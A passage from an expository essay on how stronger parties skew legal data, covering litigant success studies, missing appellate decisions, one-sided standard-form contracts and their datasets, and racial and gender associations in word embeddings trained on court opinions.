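Farole's *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (1999) covers 1,981 decisions from five states between 1975 and 1990. The stronger side had an average advantage of 20.6 points, compared with 5.2 in the earlier state study, but governments accounted for most of it. Businesses had an advantage of only 3.2 points over individuals, which was not statistically significant. Large companies such as banks and insurers had an advantage of 11.6 points over individuals.

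The US Supreme Court doesn't fit the pattern well. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer, 1992) compared ten types of litigant over 36 years and found that those with more resources didn't consistently do better. The federal government did best, but poor individuals had an advantage over state governments, and big business did badly. The poor did better when the Court was more liberal, and businesses did better when it was more conservative.

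| Study | Courts and years | Government | Business | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | 16 state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | +11.8 (state and large city) | +3.1 (organisations) | −1.5 |
| Farole | 5 state supreme courts, 1975–1990 | +32.3 (state) | −2.4 | −12.5 |
| Songer and colleagues | Federal courts of appeals, 1925–1988 | +25.6 (federal) | −2.8 | −12.6 |
| Sheehan and colleagues | US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 (federal) | −11.9 | −17.4 |

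*Net advantage in percentage points.*

Studies of appeal courts in Canada and England have found that governments and companies do better than individuals, but in the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals did better than either. In *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, Melinda Gann Hall and Paul Brace examined all 6,750 cases that US state supreme courts decided in 1996. They found that local conditions strongly affected both which disputes between unequal parties a court heard and who won them.

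Governments have a clear advantage in most of these courts, but the evidence that businesses beat individuals is weak. The government's advantage has several possible explanations. Songer and Bowie combined federal appeals data with interviews of more than 60 judges and found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who add to their success. Governments also choose their appeals carefully. According to figures that Galanter quotes, the federal government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. Judges may also defer to the government, which would give it an advantage that doesn't come from skill or money.

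Win rates are also a poor test of Galanter's claim about rules. If both sides predict results well and settle the one-sided cases, only close cases remain, and each side will win about half of them even under a rule that strongly favours one side. Wheeler and colleagues counted who won the appeal and deliberately ignored what the court said about the law, so their count doesn't show when a company lost but persuaded the court to keep its ruling narrow. Win rates also leave out disputes that never reach court, such as those between a landlord and tenants who never sue. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on Galanter's article, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life.

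### Who gets the statutes they want

Repeat players can also lobby. Galanter quotes a lobbyist who told *The New York Times* in 1974, "The most threatening thing I can say is that we'll be back." She worked for the women's movement, so corporations aren't the only ones with the advantage of persistence, but persistence costs money. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that spending on lobbying and on litigation should affect the law in the same way. Rubin largely agreed, and suggested that both statutes and case law became more responsive to interest groups as those groups became cheaper to organise.

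*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a well-known paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examines who influences American policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each one, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. In a statistical model that included all three groups, the preferences of affluent people and interest groups had large effects, and those of middle-income people had almost none. The government adopted 18% of the changes that about 20% of affluent people supported, and 45% of those that about 80% supported.

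Critics soon challenged the finding about middle-income people. Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method greatly underestimates the middle-income group's influence. Peter Enns (2015) argued that the two groups' support rises and falls together across issues, so policy would look much the same whichever group the government followed. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent group got its way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%.

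Gilens replied that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it don't have much influence. That's a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't support the estimate of almost no influence. The data support the weaker claim that affluent people and organised groups have some extra influence, of uncertain size. They also cover only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. Pollsters rarely ask about burdens of proof or the order in which creditors get paid, the rules on which Kennedy and Pistor thought much of the advantage depends. The advantage could be small on prominent issues and large on obscure ones, but the survey data can't show whether it is.

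### Disputes that leave no opinion

After a court or legislature makes a rule, the documents that apply it may not reach a dataset. *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) surveys the types, sources and possible effects of bias in legal data, and calls for closer scrutiny of the case law that developers use for generative models. Bias can enter through what a judge writes, but also much earlier, because most disputes never produce a judgment with reasons.

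Stronger parties most often shape the legal record through settlement. A settlement usually ends the case without a ruling, and the parties often agree to keep the terms secret. In the insurance example, the 50 settled disputes are the ones whose facts favour claimants. The remaining opinions would give a model trained on them few examples of strong claims against the insurer, even though half of all the claims were strong.

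Private arbitration removes whole categories of dispute from the courts. Many companies' standard terms require customers and employees to take complaints to an arbitrator, whose decision is usually confidential and sets no precedent. California makes arbitration providers publish basic facts about consumer cases, such as who won and how much they were awarded. Researchers can calculate win rates from these records, but the records don't include the arbitrator's reasoning.

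Other cases go to court but end without anyone arguing about the law. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant didn't respond. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that more than 70% of debt collection suits ended this way in the places that had data. The order may contain little more than two names and a sum of money. It usually doesn't cover whether the debt was real or the papers went to the right address, because nobody argued about either.

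Ordinary people appear in routine debt cases mainly as defendants. Galanter cites a study of four small-town Californian small claims courts, which found that individuals made up 16% of the plaintiffs and more than 93% of the defendants. Yet routine debt cases produce very little text. A dispute between two companies can fill hundreds of pages with arguments and reasons, so it may take up more space in a legal corpus than a thousand debt cases.

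### Opinions that never reach a database

Many judges' decisions are also missing from the databases that lawyers and researchers use. US federal courts of appeals publish only some of their decisions as binding precedent and label the rest "unpublished". *Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) puts the unpublished share at nearly 90%. Despite the label, many of these decisions are available online, and for years scholars assumed that nearly all of them were.

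*Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) found that the three main commercial legal databases, Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law, lacked many decisions from the US federal courts of appeals. The twelve regional courts reported 34,045 decisions on the merits in the year to September 2017. McAlister searched each database for everything from the same courts and dates. The largest result was 24,826, so about 27% were missing. Coverage varied greatly by court. Westlaw returned 3,303 results for the Fourth Circuit, which had reported 3,397 decisions, but only 1,853 for the Sixth Circuit, which had reported 3,616.

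Most of the gap comes from how courts label decisions and what they charge for access to them. Access to Law's *Legal Information Report 2007-1* (2007) explains that the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal courts to put all their opinions on public websites, but judges choose which decisions to call opinions. A decision they call a "judgment" instead may be available only through PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, which charges fees. Commercial databases don't routinely pay those fees, so they don't collect these decisions.

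These counts are approximate. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a reply, notes that McAlister relied on summary statistics and left out the Federal Circuit, which hears patent and other appeals. She acknowledges that her searches also picked up some duplicates and procedural orders. The true gap would therefore be larger, because some of the search results weren't merits decisions.

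The missing decisions appear to come disproportionately from appeals by people without lawyers, people convicted of crimes and noncitizens. Kagan and colleagues found that Westlaw had almost none of the immigration decisions they sought. McAlister (2023) adds that when an appellant has no lawyer, the court's decision tends to be much shorter than in a similar case with lawyers, and less likely to become precedent. Even a complete collection would therefore contain less reasoning about the claims of people without lawyers.

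The direction of this bias isn't obvious. People without lawyers lose most of their appeals, so leaving those appeals out can make courts seem more favorable to individuals than they are. This may be one reason the federal government's advantage was larger in the 1986 study, which included unpublished decisions, than in the later study of published ones. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A corpus that omits such appeals can understate how often weak parties lose and also lack the few decisions that would help them win.

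Publication also depends on who wrote the opinion. *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (Varsava, 2024) found that federal appeals courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and opinions by white judges than by Black judges, when other factors were equal. Later opinions also cited women and Black judges less. Their reasoning would therefore appear less often in a model's training data, both in the original opinions and in quotations.

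Some gaps in the legal record are accidental. In 2019 the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported that three published Michigan precedents on protection orders were missing from Westlaw, including the state's two leading cases on free speech and restraining orders. The blog's *Dark Law* (2019) records that the problem was gone a week later. People who lose an unpublished appeal without a lawyer are unlikely to get a correction that quickly.

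Open collections also have gaps. The federal filings in the Pile of Law come from CourtListener's archive of PACER documents, which depends heavily on users who pay for documents and share them. A prisoner's appeal will probably attract far fewer such users than a famous lawsuit between technology companies. Henderson and colleagues warn that toxicity filters may also affect who is represented.

Coverage of tribal courts is even thinner. The United States recognises more than 570 Native American tribes, and many run their own courts, but commercial databases cover only some of these courts, and some don't publish opinions at all. The Navajo Nation is easier to study than most because it has issued law reports for decades. Federal opinions about tribes are much easier to find, so a model can be trained on *Johnson v. M'Intosh* and two centuries of opinions that quote it, but on very little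 of how tribal judges reason about land or family. In a small community, an opinion can identify people even without their names, and tribes may reasonably want to decide for themselves what outsiders can copy, so collecting more opinions is not automatically the right answer.

### Why reweighting can't replace a missing case

Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by counting some items more than once. If a case has probability *π* of reaching the dataset, they give it a weight of

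weight = 1 / *π*

Suppose a database holds 90% of appeals by people with lawyers and 50% of appeals by people without them. Weighting each appeal in the first group by about 1.1 and each in the second by 2 makes the totals match the real numbers of appeals. But the weighted data are accurate only if the missing appeals in each group are similar to the ones in the database.

*Jones v. Gelb* (2017), one of McAlister's missing decisions, shows how giving extra weight to the available cases can fail to correct for the missing ones. Antonio Jones, a prisoner without a lawyer, said that an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat in full restraints after knee surgery. The First Circuit, relying on decisions from other circuits, ruled that his claim against the officer could go to a jury. Courts reversed in fewer than 5% of such prisoners' appeals that year, and the First Circuit did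 so in no other state prisoner's appeal. The decision isn't in Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law, so a researcher who gave extra weight to the state prisoners' appeals in those databases would mostly be adding weight to defeats.

The formula fails for disputes that never produce an opinion, because their probability of reaching the dataset is zero and no weight can make up for that. In the insurance example, courts decided 50 cases, and claimants won 10 of them. A researcher who somehow knew that the sides were evenly matched could count each of those 10 wins four times to balance the insurer's 40. But all 10 wins came from disputes whose facts favoured the insurer, so the opinions explain why a claimant with a weak case might sometimes win. The reweighted dataset would still lack opinions explaining why claimants with strong cases should win, because no judge wrote them.

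Giving an opinion a weight of four when training a language model is much like showing it to the model four times. The model becomes more likely to reproduce that opinion's wording and arguments, but it doesn't learn the arguments of a different case.

Money and better court practices could fill some of the gaps. Every decision McAlister counted as missing is available on PACER, and she recommends that courts post all final decisions by judges on free websites. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) similarly calls on lawyers and AI developers to release open legal materials. A corpus that includes the repudiated *Plessy* decision could then include *Jones* as well. Settlements and defaults are harder to add because there is often no reasoning to release. Developers could write realistic examples of the missing disputes, but they would have to guess how a court would have decided them.

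## Contracts written by the stronger side

A company that lets 500 flats usually has one lease, which its lawyer wrote, and each new tenant either signs it or looks elsewhere. The company can get the rule it wants without winning a case or lobbying a legislature. Nobody argues the tenant's side when the lawyer writes the lease, whereas both sides usually have a chance to argue before a court issues an opinion.

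Lawyers call such an agreement a standard-form contract. The customer can turn down the whole deal but can't change a clause. Lawyers usually adapt a form that worked before, and template companies sell similar forms to other landlords, so a clause that protected one client can end up in thousands of leases. Property developers once copied racial covenants, which barred Black buyers, into house deeds in the same way. Copying affects language models because they learn to give common wording a high probability. Model developers often remove exact duplicates from training data, but this doesn't remove leases that differ only in the name and the rent.

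Courts tend to read an ambiguous clause against whoever drafted it, and they refuse to enforce some clauses altogether. But an unenforceable clause can still be useful to a landlord if tenants believe it is binding, so it may stay in the lease form for years. A model can't learn from the lease alone which clauses a court would enforce.

### Scoring software licences against default rules

To show that a contract favours its drafter, a researcher needs a baseline. *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2007) uses the law's default rules, which apply when a contract doesn't mention a point. Under US sales law, for example, a merchant's goods normally come with an implied promise that they are fit for ordinary use, and a seller who breaks that promise may owe damages for the resulting losses.

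A simple score of this kind gives a term −1 if it is worse for the buyer than the default, 0 if it is the same and +1 if it is better. Suppose a licence disclaims the implied promise (−1), caps damages at the purchase price (−1) and adds a year of free support (+1). Its net score is −1, a slight bias towards the seller.

Marotta-Wurgler examined the terms on acceptance, permitted use, transfer, warranties, liability, support and disputes in 647 software licences from various markets. Almost all the licences favoured the software company on balance. Larger firms offered more one-sided terms, and so did younger firms once she accounted for size. Business buyers got much the same terms as the general public, so it seems unlikely that firms wrote the terms mainly to exploit naive consumers.

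Market power doesn't explain the data well. *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2008), a second analysis of the same 647 licences, found that firms with high and low market shares offered similar terms, as did firms in markets with few and many competitors. A small firm with many rivals can therefore still be the stronger side in the narrow sense that it writes the contract.

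Competition can improve the terms only if customers compare them. Some economists argue that a few careful readers are enough, because a seller that can't tell them apart from other shoppers has to offer everyone decent terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested this in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

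Making the terms more prominent barely increases how many people read them. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households across 81 software retailers and estimated that requiring shoppers to click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 0.36 percentage points. She counted anyone who had the licence open for one second as a reader, although the average licence was about 2,300 words. Skipping the licence may be sensible when its clauses rarely matter and the customer can't change them.

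Licences also change in response to court rulings. Between 2003 and 2010, the average consumer software licence became longer and more favourable to the seller, and terms that courts had become more willing to enforce grew more common. A company that wins a precedent about its fine print can therefore affect many other companies' contracts.

A net bias doesn't prove that customers are worse off overall. A company that accepts less liability may charge a lower price, and the default rules aren't neutral. The score measures only who gained from departing from them. The Stanford legal scholar Mark Lemley thinks these departures have gone too far. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Mark Lemley paper proposes presumption*, he argues that customs and default rules governed most deals for most of history, and that contract law has since become a way for large businesses to impose terms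 on others. He proposes a presumption that standard forms cannot change the defaults. If courts adopted it, most of the terms that count against buyers in a score like this would presumptively have no effect.

### Whose contracts reach the datasets

Most large contract datasets contain few agreements like these. US securities rules require public companies to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them in its free EDGAR database. EDGAR is one of the Pile of Law's sources.

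*The Material Contracts Corpus* (Adelson and Nyarko, 2025) contains just over a million contracts that companies filed from 2000 to 2023. Companies generally have to file only contracts "not made in the ordinary course of business", which excludes most contracts that ordinary people sign. Employment agreements make up 38.8% of the collection, but they are with executives, board members and other key people, and the category also includes pension and incentive plans. Leases make up 2.9%, and the tenant or landlord is typically a public company.

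Some organisations appear in far more contracts than others. Of the 480,829 parties that Adelson and Nyarko identified, nearly half appear in only one contract, while the hundredth most frequent party appears in 1,225. Banks and other financial institutions are especially common because they lend to so many of the companies, and this makes them repeat players in contract drafting, much as insurers are in court.

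The best-known labelled dataset draws on the same source. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had law students mark clauses in 510 EDGAR contracts that covered any of 41 things lawyers look for, from the governing law to limits on competition. Experienced lawyers checked the results, and the dataset has 13,101 labelled clauses. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that cheap automated review would help individuals and small firms, who often sign contracts without reading them, but they acknowledge that EDGAR contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general.

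Contracts between well-advised companies are probably less one-sided than consumer terms, so a model trained mainly on EDGAR would learn from many terms that were actually negotiated, but from few of the contracts that tenants or warehouse workers sign. CUAD's categories reflect corporate concerns. One group covers clauses that restrict how a company can run its business, and the question about unlimited liability is whether "a party's" liability is uncapped, with no need to identify which party's.

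An executive's contract is a poor guide to an ordinary worker's. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) examines the contracts of people who review online content for two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance. One Teleperformance contract set pay at 30,000 Kenyan shillings, about $230, including a housing allowance. Both companies tied bonuses of up to 20% of monthly gross salary to targets that the contracts didn't specify. They also reserved broad rights to relocate staff, and some workers reported learning only when they arrived at work that they had been moved to a different office.

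### Terms of service under EU law

*CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) presents a smaller dataset of consumer contracts. It contains the terms of service of 50 large online platforms, including Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and Uber, with labels marking clauses that might be unfair to consumers.

They used the test in the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. A term is unfair if it meets both of these conditions:

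1. The parties did not negotiate it individually.
2. Contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment.

Every term of service meets the first condition, so whether it is unfair depends on the second. The directive lists examples, and the EU's Court of Justice has decided some cases. Lippi and colleagues labeled clauses "clearly unfair" if, for example, they forced a consumer to sue in another country. They used "potentially unfair" where there was a good argument that a clause was unfair but no ruling, as with clauses that let a company change the terms whenever it likes.

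Of the 12,011 sentences in the 50 documents, 1,032 (8.6%) were at least potentially unfair. The share was 11.0% without fragments of fewer than five words, and it ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of the caller-identification service TrueCaller. The most common problems were limits on the company's liability (296 clauses) and rights to end the service unilaterally (236). All but one of the documents had a clause allowing the company to change the terms or the service.

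These percentages measure how much of the text is suspect, but they are a poor measure of how much harm it does. One sentence that excludes liability for personal injury could matter more than the rest of the document. Whether a clause is suspect also depends on where the consumer lives. A clause that requires arbitration is suspect under the EU test, but US courts generally enforce it. Twitter's separate terms for EU residents had no arbitration, jurisdiction or choice-of-law clauses. Consumer law may well explain the difference, but the other platforms' terms show how weak enforcement can be. Few consumers go to court, and the agencies that can sue for them don't always have the money.

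*LexGLUE* (2021), a widely used set of legal tests for language models, leaves out CUAD, partly because every model scored so badly on it, but includes the CLAUDETTE sentences under the name UNFAIR-ToS. A developer can therefore train a model to recognise terms that are unfair to consumers, at least by European standards. The phrases that helped Lippi and colleagues' software find such terms included "we may", "any time" and "sole discretion", which often appear where a company gives itself permission to do something.

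### Measuring power through "shall" and "may"

Economists have turned this observation into a way of measuring power in contracts. Ash, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Extraction of Workplace Rights and Duties from Collective Bargaining Agreements*, built a program that works out who must, may and may not do what. Arold, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Do Words Matter?*, applied an updated version to 32,402 English-language union contracts from Canada, dating from 1986 to 2015. It works in five steps:

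1. Split the contract into sentences and find the subject and verb of each.
2. Use a list of synonyms to match the subject to a party, such as the worker or the firm.
3. Check whether the auxiliary verb is strict ("shall", "must") or permissive ("may", "can"), and whether the sentence is negative.
4. Check whether the main verb is active or passive, or belongs to a special list such as "receive" and "retain".
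5. Use these features to classify the clause as an obligation, a prohibition, a permission or a right.

Here is the method on two invented lease clauses, with "landlord" and "tenant" added to the list of parties:

| Clause | Party | Auxiliary | Main verb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The landlord may enter the flat at any time." | Landlord | Permissive | Active | Landlord's permission |
| "The tenant shall pay $75 for each late payment." | Tenant | Strict | Active | Tenant's obligation |

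Both results are correct, but small changes in wording can make the program misclassify a clause. If the second clause read "The tenant shall be charged $75", the program would count the late fee as one of the tenant's rights. Its rules treat a strict auxiliary with a passive verb as a right, because in union contracts the phrase is usually something like "shall be paid". The classifications were highly accurate in hand checks on union contracts, but anyone using the method on leases would have to check it again.

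Arold and colleagues classified about 3.2 million clauses in the Canadian contracts:

| Party | Obligations | Rights | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20.9% | 22.9% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Firm | 24.7% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Union | 7.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Managers | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

*Share of all classified clauses.*

*The Language of Contract*, an earlier draft by Ash, MacLeod and Naidu (2019), describes the same pattern, in which obligations fall about equally on firms and workers while entitlements go mostly to workers. The firm has a general right to manage, so it can decide anything that the contract doesn't restrict and has little need to write its rights down. Workers can't claim a right that the contract leaves out. Counting written entitlements would therefore overstate how much control Canadian workers have over their workplaces.

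In a lease, by contrast, leaving a term out can help the tenant. A tenant in a common-law country normally has exclusive possession of the home, so deleting the clause that lets the landlord enter would usually be to the tenant's advantage. A count of rights and permissions is therefore weak evidence about power unless it is compared with the default rules, as in Marotta-Wurgler's work.

Comparing similar contracts is more informative, because they share roughly the same default. Arold and colleagues found that firms whose contracts gave workers more rights also scored higher on the worker-friendly parts of a separate survey of management practices. When demand for labour rose and workers had better alternatives, new contracts contained a larger share of worker rights. This is good evidence that bargaining power affects the text of contracts.

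The rights also seem to be worth something. *Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a rise of one standard deviation in their share of the contract was worth 5.7% of wages, up from about 5.4% in the 2024 draft. But these workers had a union to negotiate for them, which most tenants and users of online services don't have.

### When a model drafts the contract

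A model asked for "a standard residential lease" will probably produce something close to the leases in its training data, and landlords or their lawyers wrote most of those. The draft could then favour landlords without anyone intending it. The same could happen with employment agreements and consumer terms.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Models are trained on advice for tenants, consumer statutes and complaints about unfair clauses as well as leases, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant may encourage balanced drafts. The user can also say whose side to take. If a landlord asks for a lease that protects landlords, a human lawyer would write a one-sided draft too. The effect is more worrying when a user asks for a "fair" contract, or when a tenant asks whether a lease is safe to sign.

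Language models could plausibly favour the side that usually drafts a lease, employment agreement or set of consumer terms, but no one has measured this. Existing benchmarks mostly test other things. *ContractEval* (2025), for example, uses CUAD's contracts and expert labels to test whether models can find clauses that carry legal risks. A model can do well on this test without giving equally good advice to both sides.

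A researcher could easily measure whether a model's contracts favour one side. They could ask it for three leases for the same flat, one written for the tenant, one for the landlord and one for neither, and score each against the local default rules, with positive scores favouring the tenant. Suppose the tenant's version scores +4, the landlord's −6 and the neutral one −4. The neutral draft is then 80% of the way from the tenant's version to the landlord's. The midpoint wouldn't necessarily be fair, but a consistent lean across many prompts and places would show which side the model favours by default. To test contract review, the researcher could submit the same lease as a tenant and then as a landlord, and compare how many clauses harmful to each the model fails to flag.

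### Apple's terms in Claude's 2023 constitution

The AI company Anthropic made more deliberate use of one set of consumer terms, Apple's terms of service, in training its model Claude. In 2023, it published a list of principles for training the model, called a constitution. Many of the principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a few came from Apple's terms. Anthropic explained that the declaration, written in 1948, didn't cover problems such as data privacy and online impersonation, which large technology platforms had already had to deal with.

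The principles based on Apple's terms favoured responses that contained less offensive, deceptive or harmful content and less private information about other people. They resemble the rules that platforms set for what users may post. Anthropic didn't adopt the kinds of clause that CLAUDETTE flags, such as limits on the company's liability, so the example is weak evidence that Claude learned to favour companies over their customers. The stronger objection is that Apple wrote its terms to run its own services, and its customers had no say in them. Kolt and colleagues complain more broadly that developers often choose such principles opaquely and with too little public input. In this case, Anthropic at least named its source, so people could object to it.

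In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles with a much longer document that explains how Claude should behave and why, so the principles based on Apple's terms no longer exist as separate rules. The new document still covers privacy and honesty, but Anthropic now gives its own reasons for them.

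## Associations learned from court opinions and legislation

Court opinions describe the people in a dispute, often at length, and report who won, whereas a lease contains little about its parties beyond their names. Several groups of researchers have trained word embeddings on millions of opinions and checked which words are close to which people's names. They found clear differences by race and gender, which remained when they left out the older opinions, but it is much harder to establish what these differences mean.

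### How the association test works

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT adapts a psychological test that times people as they sort words, on the theory that people sort faster when a pairing fits associations they already hold. It uses cosine similarity instead of speed.

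The researcher chooses two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as surnames from two groups, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as words for winning and losing. Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

The effect size, *d*, then compares the two target lists:

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across *X* and *Y* together

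The effect size runs from −2 to 2. A positive value means that the words in *X* lean towards *A* more than the words in *Y* do. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The following example uses invented cosines for four surnames, two held mostly by white Americans and two held mostly by Hispanic Americans.

| Surname | Cosine with "granted" | Cosine with "denied" | *s* |
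|---|---|---|---|
| Yeager | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Schuster | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Orozco | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Barajas | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The first pair averages 0.07 and the second −0.01, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.05, so

*d* = 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6

This is a very large effect, but chance alone would produce it one time in six, because one of the six ways to split four names into two pairs gives a difference this large. Real tests use longer lists for this reason.

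The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how far apart they are. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.6. It can also miss associations completely. Suppose Yeager and Orozco both scored 0.10 while Schuster and Barajas both scored −0.10. Every name would have a strong association, but *d* would be zero. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves this in general and warns against treating a low effect size as a guarantee of low bias. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), the test can confirm that a stereotype exists but can't rule one out.

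Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words such as "love" and "honest", with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were associated more with career words and female names more with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Across 50 occupations, the closer an occupation's word was to female words, the more women worked in that occupation according to US labour statistics, with a correlation of 0.90. An association can therefore accurately reflect who does which job, whatever the reasons for that division of labour.

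### Twelve million American opinions

In *Racial bias in legal language* (2019), Douglas Rice, Jesse Rhodes and Tatishe Nteta carried out the first large test of court opinions. They found racial bias in embeddings trained on appellate opinions from US state and federal courts.

Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, used about ten times as many opinions. Their corpus contains over 12 million, from 1,949 current and historic jurisdictions, and the oldest dates from 1650. They began by applying the original word lists:

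| Target lists | Attribute lists | Web text | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| European and African American first names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Male and female first names | Career, family | 1.81 | 1.75 |

*Effect sizes. A positive value means that the first target list leans towards the first attribute list.*

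The gender effect is nearly as large in court opinions as in web text. The racial effect is smaller in opinions, but so is the effect for flowers and insects, presumably because judges seldom write about either. The smaller racial effect is therefore poor evidence that opinions are less biased than web text.

First names are poorly suited to studying court opinions, because a typical opinion gives a person's full name once and then uses the surname. A plaintiff named Gerald Bostock, for example, becomes "Mr. Bostock". Matthews and colleagues therefore used surnames as a proxy for race. They chose names that belong to members of one racial group more than 90% of the time, according to the 2010 US census. They aimed for 200 names per group, each appearing in at least 300 opinions.

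The proxy works better for some groups than for others. Many Black Americans share surnames such as Williams with white Americans, so the list of 164 African American names covers only people with distinctive surnames. For Native Americans and Alaska Natives, the researchers found only 46 usable names and had to accept any that appeared in 30 opinions, because few tribal court opinions are in the databases. The shortage of names makes it harder to measure how other courts' opinions treat tribal members.

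They also replaced the attribute words with two new pairs of lists. One pair covers outcomes, contrasting "grant", "accept" and "affirm" with "deny", "decline" and "vacate". The other covers legal sentiment. They built it by starting with words judges use to approve or disapprove, such as "correct" and "erroneous", and adding words with similar embeddings.

With these lists, African American and Hispanic surnames leaned towards the unfavourable side of both legal tests, compared with European surnames. The gender results depended on which words stood for men and women:

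| Words for men and women | Pleasant–unpleasant | Legal sentiment | Grant–deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| General terms ("he", "woman") | −0.197 | 0.089 | 0.457 |
| Judges' first names | −0.495 | −0.254 | 0.603 |
| First names from the original test | 0.208 | −0.198 | 0.506 |

*Effect sizes. A positive value means that male words lean towards the favourable side.*

### Pleasant words and unfavourable outcomes

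General terms for women were slightly closer to pleasant words than terms for men were, but further from words for winning. The contrast was sharper for Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, which had a large positive association with pleasant words and a large negative one on legal sentiment. Hispanic surnames had a small negative association with pleasant words but large negative associations on both legal lists. A developer who screened a legal model with the standard test could easily conclude that it favoured women and Asian Americans.

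This is possible because a judge can describe a plaintiff as honest and still deny her motion. The general list of unpleasant words also includes "murder", "assault" and "jail", which in court opinions often just name what the case is about. Men make up most criminal defendants, so male terms will lie close to such words regardless of what judges think of men.

The positive legal list contains many words for people's character, such as "courteous", "punctual" and "thrifty", while the negative list mostly contains words for bad arguments, such as "meritless", "untenable" and "unsupported". A surname could therefore score badly because it belongs to people who make arguments in court rather than to people whom witnesses describe.

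The outcome list counts "affirm" as a good result and "vacate" as a bad one, which is correct only for the party that won in the lower court. When an appeal court vacates a conviction, the defendant has won. Since people convicted of crimes bring many appeals, this could distort the scores of any group overrepresented among them. Matthews and colleagues found a gap between general male and female terms on this list in six of the seven areas of law they examined. The exception was criminal law, where the labels are least reliable.

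### Leaving out the older opinions

Matthews and colleagues tested whether the skew comes from opinions like *Dred Scott* and *Plessy* by training new embeddings on seven parts of the corpus. The parts start in 1865, 1896, 1930, 1954, 1968, 1980 and 2000, and all end in 2020. Several of the starting years mark legal landmarks, such as *Plessy* in 1896 and *Brown* in 1954.

Training only on opinions from 2000 to 2020 did not remove the skew. African American and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large unfavourable associations on both legal tests at every cutoff. The legal sentiment effect shrank slightly as older opinions were excluded, but the grant–deny effect hardly changed. For Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, the unfavourable grant–deny association was strongest in the newest opinions. The link between men and careers also appeared at every cutoff.

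This is bad news for developers, because a date filter is the easiest remedy available. It is weaker evidence about history, because all seven parts include the opinions from 2000 to 2020. Recent decades probably supply a large share of the text, so the results were likely to be similar. The researchers said they wanted to know what a date filter would do for a legal product, not to measure how biased each period was.

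Jinturkar et al. (2023), in *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions*, analysed over 6 million federal and state cases from 1860 to 2009. In nearly every period and region, traditionally Black names were more closely associated with unpleasant words and traditionally white names with pleasant ones. They found no evidence that opinions from before 1950 showed more racial bias than later ones, or that opinions from the Northeast had changed more than those from the South.

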